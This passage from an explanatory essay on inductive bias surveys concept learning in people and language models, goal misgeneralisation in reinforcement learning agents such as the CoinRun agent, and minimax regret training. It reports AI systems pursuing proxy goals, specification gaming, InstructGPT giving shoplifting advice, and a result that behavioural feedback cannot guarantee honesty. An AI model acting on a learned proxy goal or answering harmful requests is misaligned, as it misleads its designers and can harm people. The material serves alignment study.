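This is the value if every patient whose blood pressure was not at *Z* = 1 in training would recover with *d*\* and none would with *d*. An observer can rule out *d*\* if the value is above zero. For treatment 1 over treatment 0 it is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and for treatment 0 over treatment 1 it is −0.8, so the observer can't rule out either. Ruling out a treatment is easier if the new situation was common in training. If 90% of ordinary patients had been at *Z* = 1, and treatment 1 had cured all of them and treatment 0 only half, the value would have been 0.9 − 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, and the observer could have ruled out treatment 0.

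Weaker assumptions make the bounds looser. If the program's beliefs about training may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the program knows that something about blood pressure will change but the observer has no information about how, the bound is −1, the lowest possible value, and no record of behaviour can rule anything out.

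For a trained system, the most doubtful assumption is that the observer can see the agent's utility, because the system may have learned a proxy goal. Suppose the program uses its own measure of health, which counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who recover, whatever their treatment and blood pressure. The bounds are then −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing is known about how the proxy relates to recovery, both bounds fall to −1. The method therefore gives useful predictions about a proxy goal only if the observer already knows a good deal about it.

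Some counterfactual beliefs can't be determined even when the agent's utility is known. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an agent believes a person would have had the same outcome in a different group, such as another gender or race. If 60% of the person's actual group have a good outcome, the training record is consistent with any belief about the effect of switching groups, from a 60-percentage-point drop in the rate of good outcomes to a 40-point rise. Whatever the percentage, the range is 100 points wide and includes zero.

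The medical program has one model or the other, or at least behaves as though it does. Testing it on patients who take the second drug would show which treatment it chooses, so the observer is uncertain about that choice for lack of evidence. The man with the alarm clock is a harder case, because the observer already knows everything he would do. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an agent by its policies after every intervention, as Richens and Everitt do, and prove that even perfect feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent.

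### What an agent would conclude on reflection

Some philosophers identify what a person really values with what they would value in ideal conditions, for example if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned without error and had plenty of time to think. One can say the same about concepts. If someone would stop calling a husky a wolf after seeing its pedigree, their word "wolf" does not apply to huskies. Ordinary mistakes are therefore less of a problem for this view than for one based on plain dispositions.

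Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, objects that different idealisations give different answers. Suppose someone is unsure whether a cross between a wolf and a dog is a wolf. She might say yes after a year of study with geneticists and no after a year with dog breeders, even if she learned only true things and reasoned well in both cases. Asking which kind of study she would choose on reflection doesn't help, because we would first have to say what kind of reflection we mean.

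There is some evidence that real judgements depend on the route in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values, and others in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one side. These people were far from ideal conditions, so the studies don't show that ideal reflection would reach different conclusions by different routes, but they do make it risky to assume that it would reach only one.

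A defender could accept only the answers that every sensible kind of reflection leads to. That would still settle that a husky is not a wolf, but probably not what to call the cross. Carlsmith concludes that people cannot forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and have to take an active part in creating themselves. On that view, someone unsure about the cross will sometimes have to decide how to use the word, because her present attitudes do not determine the answer.

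## Four numbers that fit many concepts: how people and language models choose

Although a cross between a wolf and a dog may call for a decision, people often extend a few examples to new cases without any sense of deciding, and different people extend them in the same way. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), Joshua Tenenbaum used a number game to study how people do this.

### The number game

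A computer program answers yes or no to each whole number up to 100, according to a simple concept such as "odd" or "between 30 and 45". Players see one or more randomly chosen numbers that the program accepts, and judge which others it would accept. Eight people rated the probability that each of 30 test numbers belonged to the concept.

| Examples | What people answered |
|---|---|
| 16 | Fairly similar probabilities for most numbers, but slightly higher for 8 than for 9, and for 17 than for 87 |
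| 16, 8, 2, 64 | Close to 1 for powers of two and close to 0 for everything else |
| 16, 23, 19, 20 | High near the examples, and below one half for numbers more than 2 or 3 beyond the lowest or highest |

The numbers 2, 8, 16 and 64 are all powers of two, but they are also all even and all under 80. They fit "all powers of two, except 32 or 4" too, which Tenenbaum mentions as a logically possible concept that no one would think of. People overwhelmingly chose powers of two.

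### Why small concepts win

Tenenbaum explains these answers with Bayes's rule, by which a player multiplies the prior probability of each concept *h* by the probability that *h* would produce the examples *X*. If the examples are *n* independent random draws from a concept with |*h*| members, that probability is

*P*(*X* | *h*) = 1/|*h*|ⁿ if *h* contains all the examples, and 0 otherwise.

Under the size principle, smaller concepts that fit the examples become more probable relative to larger ones, and this advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. If the program accepted every even number, four random draws would be very unlikely to all be powers of two.

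| Concept | Members up to 100 | Odds that the examples give "powers of two" against it |
|---|---|---|
| powers of two, from 2 to 64 | 6 | |
| even numbers | 50 | (50/6)⁴, about 4,800 to 1 |
| numbers from 2 to 64 | 63 | (63/6)⁴, about 12,200 to 1 |
| powers of two except 32 | 5 | (5/6)⁴, about 1 to 2 |
| powers of two except 32 or 4 | 4 | (4/6)⁴, about 1 to 5 |

The last row contains only the four examples, and no concept fits them better. Only the prior can exclude the exceptions, so a player who went by the examples alone would never accept a new number.

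The principle also depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose a player picks the numbers 2, 8, 16 and 64 and asks the program about each. Under every concept that contains all four, the program is certain to answer yes each time, so the concept's size makes no difference. The same is true for Goodman's emerald hunters, because they pick stones and then look at the colour.

### The concepts a player considers

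Tenenbaum's model considers 5,083 concepts, of which 5,050 are intervals of consecutive numbers and 33 are mathematical, such as primes, multiples of small numbers and numbers that end in the same digit. The model divides half of the prior probability equally among the mathematical concepts and the other half among the intervals, giving more to medium-sized ones. "Powers of two except 32" is not one of the 5,083 concepts, so its prior is zero and no examples could lead the model to it.

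The model judges a new number by adding up the probabilities of all the concepts that contain it. After a single 16, many concepts remain plausible and the ratings are spread out. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, one concept has nearly all the probability, so the ratings are close to 0 or 1. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, many overlapping intervals are about equally likely, so the ratings decline gradually. The model's predictions fitted people's ratings well (*R*² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit dropped to 0.74 without the size principle, and to 0.47 when the model used only the smallest concept on its list. Eight people are a small sample, and the model had two adjustable parameters.

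Tenenbaum based the list on earlier studies of which digits people find similar. The model therefore explains how people choose among the concepts they consider, but the concepts themselves come from people. The set 2, 4, 8, 16, 37 and 64 has six members, just like the powers of two, so the examples do not favour either set until a 32 or a 37 turns up. Arithmetic gives a reason to find the powers of two more interesting, but someone could still write a program that accepts the other set.

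### A language of thought

According to one theory, such priors arise because people think in an inner language, in which they build complex concepts out of simpler ones. For a concept such as "large and red and round", early psychologists used the complexity of its formula to measure how hard it was to learn. In work on learning rules, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008) turned this idea into a prior. (This Goodman is the psychologist Noah Goodman, not the philosopher Nelson Goodman.) A grammar builds formulas at random, and a formula's probability depends on the steps needed to build it.

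A simplified grammar shows the effect on the four numbers. Suppose that after choosing "powers of two", a learner adds an exception one time in ten and picks the excepted number at random from 1 to 100. "Powers of two except 32" then starts out 1,000 times less probable than "powers of two". The four examples double its relative probability, which leaves odds of about 480 to 1 against it. If the draws continued and 32 never came up, the version with the exception would become more probable after 38 examples in all, since (6/5)³⁸ is about 1,020. This seems sensible, because a run that long without a 32 would be a good reason to suspect that 32 was excluded.

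This prior depends on the basic vocabulary, as do the priors based on description length. But here the vocabulary is the learner's own, and experiments can provide evidence about it. Steven Piantadosi and colleagues showed in 2016 that different sets of basic logical operations predict different learning curves. People's answers fitted a rich set of operations better than a minimal set from which the others could be defined. So the choice of vocabulary is less of an obstacle to predicting what people will do.

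### Shape bias in children

Children's first words show that learning can shape a prior. In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children an unfamiliar object and called it a "dax", an invented name. The children tended to apply the name to other objects of the same shape, even if they differed in size or material. This shape bias was stronger in three-year-olds than in two-year-olds, and weaker when the experimenters asked about similar objects without using a name.

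Smith and colleagues later taught 17-month-olds the names of several categories of object that differed in shape. The children then extended new names by shape, and they learned more object names outside the laboratory than untrained children. A prior can therefore come partly from earlier examples, but learning from those examples also requires some prior, if only a tendency to notice shape.

Children don't always go by shape. Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman told four-year-olds one fact about a bird's heart and a different fact about a bat's heart, then asked about another bird that looked like the bat. The children went by category rather than appearance about 68% of the time. Children use different similarities for questions about names and questions about an animal's insides, so a single ranking of features would predict their answers badly.

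Adults learning words also combine a prior with the size principle. Tenenbaum showed people photographs labeled with words from an invented language. When they saw one dalmatian called a "blicket", they gave graded answers about other dogs and animals. After seeing three, they quickly narrowed the word to dalmatians, presumably because three random dogs would be unlikely to share a breed.

### Examples in a prompt

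A language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. If the examples fit two rules equally well, the model's choice between them must come from its earlier training or from something else in the prompt.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested this on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model. Each prompt contained 16 examples. In one test, the reviews labelled 1 were positive and ended with an exclamation mark, and those labelled 0 were negative and ended with a full stop. The experimenters then gave the models reviews where the two cues disagreed, such as a complaint that ended with an exclamation mark. The basic version, davinci, labelled these reviews by sentiment 98.3% of the time.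 text-davinci-002, which was further trained to follow instructions, did so 99.1% of the time.

They then tried to steer the models towards the other cue. In one condition, they changed half the examples so that sentiment no longer predicted their labels. In others, they replaced the labels 1 and 0 with words related to the intended cue, stated the rule at the start of the prompt, or explained the label after each example. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 still used sentiment.

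| Intended cue | Original prompt | Half the examples changed | Label words | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| final punctuation | 99.1% | 98.0% | 96.6% | 85.4% | 50.5% |
| film or restaurant review | 92.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 26.4% |
| length | 98.6% | 76.1% | 27.7% | 81.1% | 42.6% |
| words in capitals | 98.4% | 56.2% | 87.2% | 61.7% | 56.0% |

The model's preference for sentiment over the source of the review was strong but easy to reverse. It still preferred sentiment to punctuation after eight examples that contradicted the sentiment rule. A player who followed Bayes's rule and trusted the labels would have given up that rule after the first one. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a familiar task rather than by learning the rule from the examples. The model might also have been bad at using the final punctuation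 mark, so its answers may reflect limited ability as well as a preference. A score near 50% is hard to interpret because a model that always gave the same label would also get it.

The two versions differed more on other tasks. When the usual task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, davinci followed it in 31.9% of the cases where the cues disagreed, and text-davinci-002 did so in 66.1%. In the remaining cases, davinci used other features, such as the kind of text. Text-davinci-002's further training may have included similar tasks, but the two versions also had different original training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

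### People and models on the same ambiguous tasks

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", each labelled X or Y. The label might depend on whether the sentence mentioned an animal or on whether it mentioned an outdoor place. They used six such features, in three pairs.

People and many models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing, when they saw two examples that fitted both features and had no hint about which one mattered. The exception was the task where the intended rule was whether the sentence contained a word like "not". Every participant got it right, although the other feature, a proper name, fitted the examples equally well. Only 51 people took part across all six tasks, so few of them saw this one. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands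 out to people but not to models. That bias would make the same people fail if the experimenters had intended the proper name.

In another test, 96 people and several models saw 20 example sentences one at a time and were told the right answer after each guess. Each new sentence had an even chance of separating the two features, so after eight sentences an ideal learner would have less than a 1% chance of still being unsure which one defined the category. Text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the people, and both did worse than the ideal learner. The people may have been tired or distracted, and the experimenters caution against calling the model superhuman. The model was much better at doing the tasks than at describing them, and it often failed to name the hidden category when asked afterwards.

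Training on ambiguous prompts also helped. The experimenters fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. It matched text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not help. The fine-tuning prompts did not include the features in the test, so the model seems to have learned something general about using examples to tell rules apart, at least for tasks of this form.

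Ordinary requests can be ambiguous in the same way. In a further experiment, two examples showed how to set up online storage for employees with Japanese names, and both placed it in Japan. When asked to do the same for other employees, text-davinci-002 sometimes chose Japan and sometimes another region, and it chose other regions far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. One more example of the right kind nearly eliminated the problem for names of the same origin, but a user would first have to notice it.

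### Newer models

GPT-3 is a poor guide to current systems, but the choice of examples still matters. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters on two tasks whose answers were names of sports or people, using two, four or eight examples per prompt. The models gave more right answers when the examples identified the intended rule than when the examples were ambiguous, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. We would expect this if the models used the evidence in their prompts, though accuracy alone doesn't show which other rules they followed when they were wrong.

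Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the number game to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. They used 255 sets of examples from an earlier study of people and asked about every number from 1 to 100. After a single example, o1-mini usually accepted only that number, while people also accepted nearby numbers and multiples. The Bayesian model that best fit o1-mini's answers put all its prior probability on mathematical rules, compared with 90% for the one that best fit people's answers.

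A simpler model that always chose the concept with the highest likelihood described o1-mini better than the full Bayesian model did. For a single 16, that concept is the interval from 16 to 16. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible), the simpler model scored 0.42 for o1-mini and 0.66 for people, while the best full Bayesian model scored 0.49 and 0.30. A version without the size principle did almost as well for people, at 0.33, so in these data the prior and the averaging over concepts seem to matter much more than the size principle. Bazigaran and Sohn found less structured answers from three other 2024 models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model.

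*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison and covers much more than numbers. It gave 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, the same questions that people had answered in 258 psychology experiments. On the text-only experiments, the best fit to people's average answers was *R*² = 0.59, compared with 0.93 between one half of the human participants and the other. Larger models fitted people better. Among the models with public parameters, release date made no clear difference to the fit on text once the researchers controlled for size.

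Greater competence does not seem to explain the gap. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 0.79 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73, not a significant difference. Errors in copying the experiments are also unlikely to explain it. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their answers matched the original ones better than Gemini's did (0.84 against 0.62). Gemini could name the source paper for 29 of 175 studies, but whether it could do so did not correlate significantly with how well it matched people.

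### What agreement with people would show

If a model had always extended concepts as people do, their judgements would be a good first guess at what it would do next, though agreement in one set of cases can be a poor guide to another. With four examples, o1-mini's answers in the number game were about as close to the Bayesian model's as people's were, but with one example they were much further away. Wu and colleagues also found that Gemini's fit could vary greatly between experiments in the same paper. Agreement would be better evidence if researchers knew that the model and the people shared a prior as well as a set of answers.

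People and models can agree on an answer and still be wrong. If the author of the number program excluded 32, all the people and models that accept 32 are wrong about the program. The models' answers also aren't independent of people's, because the models learned from text that people wrote. Similarly, most people would probably sort the reviews by sentiment, but that is wrong if the person asking wants them sorted by exclamation marks.

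Agreement matters more when the question is what a word means. If Kripke's proposal is right, people's shared use of "power of two" helps set the standard for applying it. A model that applies the term as they do then meets that standard, but its agreement is not a further reason to think people have chosen the right concept for a particular task.

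## The agent trained to reach a coin: two goals, one reward record

Players of the number game know that they are looking for a concept, but a reinforcement learning agent has only the rewards that follow its actions. Several goals may earn the same rewards throughout training. In work first posted in 2021, Langosco and colleagues describe their experiments as the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation. Their best-known experiment uses a video game called CoinRun.

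### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It sees only the pixels on the screen. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so memorising a sequence of moves doesn't help. The agent trained on 100,000 levels, and in every one the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

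The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent that pays no attention to the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often their agent would miss an invisible coin. It missed the visible coin less often, so the coin may have had some influence on it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

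Langosco and colleagues trained new agents with a randomly placed coin in just 2% of levels, and these agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test. Larger shares helped more. In the replication, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough. Those agents had never seen a coin in the first four fifths, so "go to the coin if it is in the last fifth, and otherwise go to the end" fitted their training equally well. Their inductive bias evidently favoured the simpler goal of going to the coin wherever it was.

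Varying the goal's location did not always work so easily. In a maze game, the agent controlled a mouse that had to find cheese placed at random within a square region in the upper right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the experimenters made the region quite large.

### Which wrong goal the agent had

Running to the end of a level is consistent with more than one goal. The agent might have been trying to move right, or to reach the wall where the coin used to be. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right.

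The agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just left of the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. So the actor had apparently learned "move right" and the critic "get to the wall". Anyone who hopes to read the agent's goal from its internal representation has to say which part's goal counts as the agent's. The actor is the obvious choice for predicting the agent's moves.

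In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying.

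Langosco and colleagues also propose a test of whether a system that scores badly is pursuing a goal at all. They compare how probable its path τ is under two mixtures. One covers agents that pursue some reward function *R*, and the other covers fixed rules that map observations to actions:

*p*_agent(τ) = Σ_R *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), *p*_device(τ) = Σ_d *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

Here η is the prior weight of each reward function or rule. If the reward is low but the first probability is higher on average than the second, the system has misgeneralised its goal. In a simple grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a random path. The same mathematics can be used to rank the goals that might explain a path, but the ranking depends on the prior. The experimenters concede that a useful prior over goals is generally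 hard to define, so the test faces the same problem that "grue" raises for hypotheses about emeralds.

### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any learning system and adds a condition. A model that pursues the wrong goal in a new situation has misgeneralised only if it also has the capabilities that the intended goal requires there. It has them if a little further training or a suitable prompt would make it do the task well. If the CoinRun agent would have had to start almost from scratch to learn to fetch a displaced coin, its failure would be a lack of skill. The 2% experiment doesn't settle this, because it used newly trained agents.

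The agent among the coloured spheres kept following its partner when an "anti-expert" took over. It is a useful example because nobody designed it to fail. Its developers wanted an agent that could learn from others. The expert bot sometimes vanished partway through a training episode, so the agent learned to follow it and remember the order. The developers also trained the agent to predict where the bot was, but never rewarded it for following.

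Language models can fail in this way without training by reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about sums such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each sum had two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns well, but when asked for 6 + 2, it tended to ask a needless question first, such as "What's 6?" All ten examples fit both the goal of asking for missing values and the goal of asking at least one question.

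### A chatbot that answers harmful requests

It can be unclear whether a system misgeneralised or its designers rewarded the wrong thing. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, on human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training included few harmful questions. If so, following either "give an informative answer" or "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" would have earned nearly the same reward in training, and the model extended the first rule to the question about stealing.

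But OpenAI had told the labellers, the people who compared the model's answers, to put helpfulness first during training. If they would have preferred the advice to a refusal, the model was doing what its training favoured and the fault lay in the reward. Researchers call this specification gaming. The diagnosis therefore depends on how the labellers would have scored a refusal.

One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for such answers were noisy because some labellers preferred the harmful answer and others didn't. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. If the guess is right, a refusal's score would have depended on which labeller received the question. There may then be no fact about what that score would have been, just as there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed.

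The difference matters for repairing the model. Adding harmful questions to the training, with the same labellers and instructions, would help if the labellers preferred refusals but make the behaviour worse if they preferred the advice.

### Whether "misgeneralisation" is the right word

Some people who work on AI alignment object to the term "goal misgeneralisation" because it suggests that the examples had one correct generalisation, which the agent missed. They add that the agent may never have had the intended goal. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people who use contraception were never pursuing reproductive fitness, so they are not misapplying a concept of it.

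A common reply is that "misgeneralisation" means behaviour that differs from what the programmers planned, which is also what they mean when they call any other program's behaviour wrong. This works well for CoinRun, because the reward function gives 10 points for the coin wherever it is. It therefore sets a standard for the test levels too, and the agent failed to meet it. The standard is less clear for the chatbot, because for questions that no labeller saw, the only standard is what the labellers would have said.

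The word is more misleading as a description of what the agent had learned. The critic's estimates were the same with and without a coin, so there is little reason to think that the agent had the goal of reaching coins and extended it badly. It had a different goal that earned the same reward, and it extended that goal consistently.

The objectors also want to separate two problems that the term covers. An agent may have a single goal that differs from the intended one in unusual cases, or it may have several goals that happened to balance in training. The agent that hoarded keys and sometimes opened chests seems to be an example of the second. But how many goals it has depends partly on our vocabulary, because if we had a single word for "keys, and to a lesser extent chests", we could say that it wanted one thing.

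### Regret instead of average reward

The experimenters could fix the CoinRun agent because they already knew what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find the levels that distinguish two goals without knowing the proxy goal in advance.

Let *V*(π; θ) be the total reward that policy π can expect on level θ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Regret is again the shortfall from the best possible policy, here on a single level:

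*G*(π; θ) = max_π′ *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ)

The objective in ordinary training is to maximise the average of *V* over the training levels. In minimax regret training, it is to minimise the policy's highest regret on any level.

Suppose that the coin is away from the end in one training level in a thousand, and that an agent running to the end of such a level never touches it. If we ignore the small penalty for taking longer, three policies compare as follows:

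| Policy | Average reward | Highest regret on any level |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin and never fails | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the coin but fails one time in 1,000 on every level | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Goes to the end and ignores the coin | 0.999 | 1 |

A policy that ignores the coin is as bad as possible when judged by highest regret, but its average reward is no worse than that of a policy that occasionally stumbles. Training never finds a perfect policy, so it may well stop at one that loses 0.001 in average reward.

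Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. If the share of levels that separate the goals is at most ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average reward in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly on new levels. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but inductive bias affects whether training finds it. Minimax regret rules out such a policy, because any policy whose highest regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best average reward on every mixture of the available levels.

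The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can combine the best behaviour for each level and have no regret anywhere. The minimum worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and so also on average over any mixture of levels.

In practice, a program called the adversary picks high-regret levels for the agent to train on. The theorem assumes that the adversary finds the worst levels and that training then finds a nearly optimal policy. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the adversary's error. It can also weaken if the agent sees only part of a level, because there may then be no single policy that is best on every level.

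Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that when the adversary picked the levels where the agent scored lowest, it mostly collected mazes in which walls made the cheese unreachable. The agent learned nothing from these mazes. Regret on an impossible level is zero, because even the best policy scores zero there.

### How well it worked

They tested the method in three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and in the third, the agent needed keys to open chests. The share of training levels that separated the goals ranged from one in 100,000 to 10%. Agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy goal unless this share was around 10%, or around 1% in the game with the dish. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

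In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels separated the goals. The best method kept the levels with the highest regret, made altered copies of them, and calculated the highest possible score exactly. It worked in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

Designers of real systems rarely know the highest possible score, so a more realistic version estimated regret from the best score that the agent had achieved on a level. In the game with keys and chests, this change made the method with altered copies do worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely scored well by chance on levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret there and passed over the levels that mattered. Simpler adversaries also failed when levels that separate the two goals were very rare. Some trained agents still missed the cheese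 in certain positions.

The form of the input also affected which goal an agent learned. In the dish game, the agent received the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When the experimenters gave each position once, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to the proxy goal. The reward was the same in both versions, so the difference came from how the input described the maze. The regret-based methods did about equally well with either input.

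### Goals that no available level separates

If no training level separated the goals, and the adversary could only copy levels or alter them without moving the cheese, it could not produce a level that separated them. It succeeded when the experimenters let it move the cheese, because it could then create such levels.

This limit follows from the definition of regret. Suppose that on every available level, the best ways to pursue the proxy goal are also best for the intended one. An agent that pursues either goal perfectly then has zero regret on all of these levels, so minimax regret gives no reason to prefer one agent over the other. One can always define a rival goal of this kind, such as "reach the coin on any level the designers can generate, and go to the end on any other". This goal resembles "grue", with the designers' level generator in place of the date. A better generator would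 rule out this goal, but one could then define another rival in the same way.

Even where some levels separate the two goals, the reward has to favour the right goal on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it does, and acknowledge that real reward functions may go wrong in unusual cases. Their method can help an agent extend the designers' goal to rare levels, but the designers must already have decided what the goal requires there.

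### Why skills may be easier to correct than goals

Skills need no such search, because a CoinRun agent that can't jump over a gap loses reward on every level with a gap, whether its goal is the coin or the end of the level. Ordinary training therefore corrects bad jumps repeatedly, but it corrects the wrong goal only on levels where the two goals lead to different behavior. The same may be true after training if the agent continues to learn from whether its plans succeed, since a bad jump hinders almost any goal, while running past a coin doesn't hinder moving right. If this argument is correct, further training could make agents much more skilled without making their goals more reliable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a warning that this could worsen outcomes, since the agent would use its greater skill to pursue the wrong goal.

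Continued training can sometimes correct a goal too. Shah and colleagues continually trained an agent with a reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. Once the agent became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and received almost no reward for a long time, then learned to leave enough of them standing. One could also say that its goal had always been to collect wood and that it had only learned to plan better. In either case, the correction came only after the trees were nearly gone, and there was no correction in a version where the trees could not grow back once all of them had been cut down.

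The best reply to the argument is that designers can choose training levels that penalize wrong goals more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to be better adversaries too, and so better at finding the rare levels on which a wrong goal loses a lot of reward. In their experiments, better adversaries generally produced more reliable goals, although the failure with keys and chests shows that a more flexible adversary can do worse if it misestimates regret. The reply also works only if the reward is right on the levels the adversary finds. If InstructGPT's labellers would have preferred advice on stealing to a refusal, refusing has high regret, and a good adversary would select such questions and train the model to answer them.

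## Agents trained on coloured shapes: predicting the goal from the training history

Changing the training levels can change which goal an agent learns. Designers would also like to predict which goal a given course of training will produce. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do this from the training history. Their agents learned to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Each goal therefore had only two features, colour and shape, and the experimenters could later test how much each one mattered.

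### One goal, then another

Each maze was a new random eight-by-eight grid, which the agent saw as an image. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The object had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus sign or ring), which made 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, either red or black, which added 12 × 8 = 96 agents. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each use one colour channel of the image, so they expected blue to give the same results as red. To test their predictions more widely, they trained another 190 agents with worthless distractor objects in the mazes, for a total of 298.

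Each test maze contained two objects. Some objects had a colour (green) or a shape (circle or hollow diamond) that no goal had ever had. The 24 objects form 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

An agent trained to reach a red cross might have to choose between a red ring and a blue cross. The training reward covers neither object, so it doesn't make either choice a mistake. In CoinRun, by contrast, the training reward still favours the coin when the coin is in a new place.

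### What the agents preferred

The agents could have behaved erratically in the tests, but mostly they did not. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs were used to predict which object the agent reached more often in each remaining pair. These predictions were correct for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The preferences were therefore close to a ranking, although this doesn't show that the agents stored one.

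On average, shape mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls of the maze were also black. But some agents favoured colour. The agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, while the one trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects.

Agents kept preferences from earlier goals after training on new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it also preferred crosses. An earlier goal could also hinder the learning of a later one if the two shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond came to value red more when it was then trained on a red cross, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. This resembles blocking, an effect psychologists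 have found in animals. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

### How to predict a preference

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the network with ten numbers, ***w***, and simulates how training changes them. A list of ten zeros and ones, *φ*, records which of the four colours and six shapes an object has. The object's value to the agent is

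*V*(*φ*) = *φ* · *S**w***.

The saliency matrix *S* determines how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability e^*V*/(1 + e^*V*).

The simulated training increases this probability for the goal object. It also gives a small bonus for randomness, with weight τ, which stops the goal's value from growing beyond 1/τ. Without distractors, every update moves ***w*** in the same direction, *S*ᵀ*φ*, so after enough training

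***w***_new = ***w***_old + [(1/τ − *V*_old) / ‖*S*ᵀ*φ*‖²] *S*ᵀ*φ*.

The settings of ***w*** that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a plane (strictly, a hyperplane), and training moves ***w*** to the nearest point on it. A second stage of training then moves ***w*** from there to the nearest point on the second goal's plane.

For example, suppose the only two features are red and cross, *S* = diag(1, 2), ***w*** starts at zero, and the target value is 5. For a red cross, *φ* is (1, 1) and *S*ᵀ*φ* is (1, 2), with a squared length of 1 + 4 = 5, so training moves ***w*** to (1, 2). A red object of another shape then has value 1 × 1 = 1, and a cross of another colour has value 2 × 2 = 4. If both are in the maze, the agent chooses the cross about 94% of the time.

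Swapping the entries gives *S* = diag(2, 1). Training then moves ***w*** to (2, 1), the red object has value 4, the cross has value 1, and the agent chooses the red object about 94% of the time. But the red cross has value 5 in both cases, so both agents reach it 99.3% of the time after training, and nobody could use their training records to tell the two agents apart.

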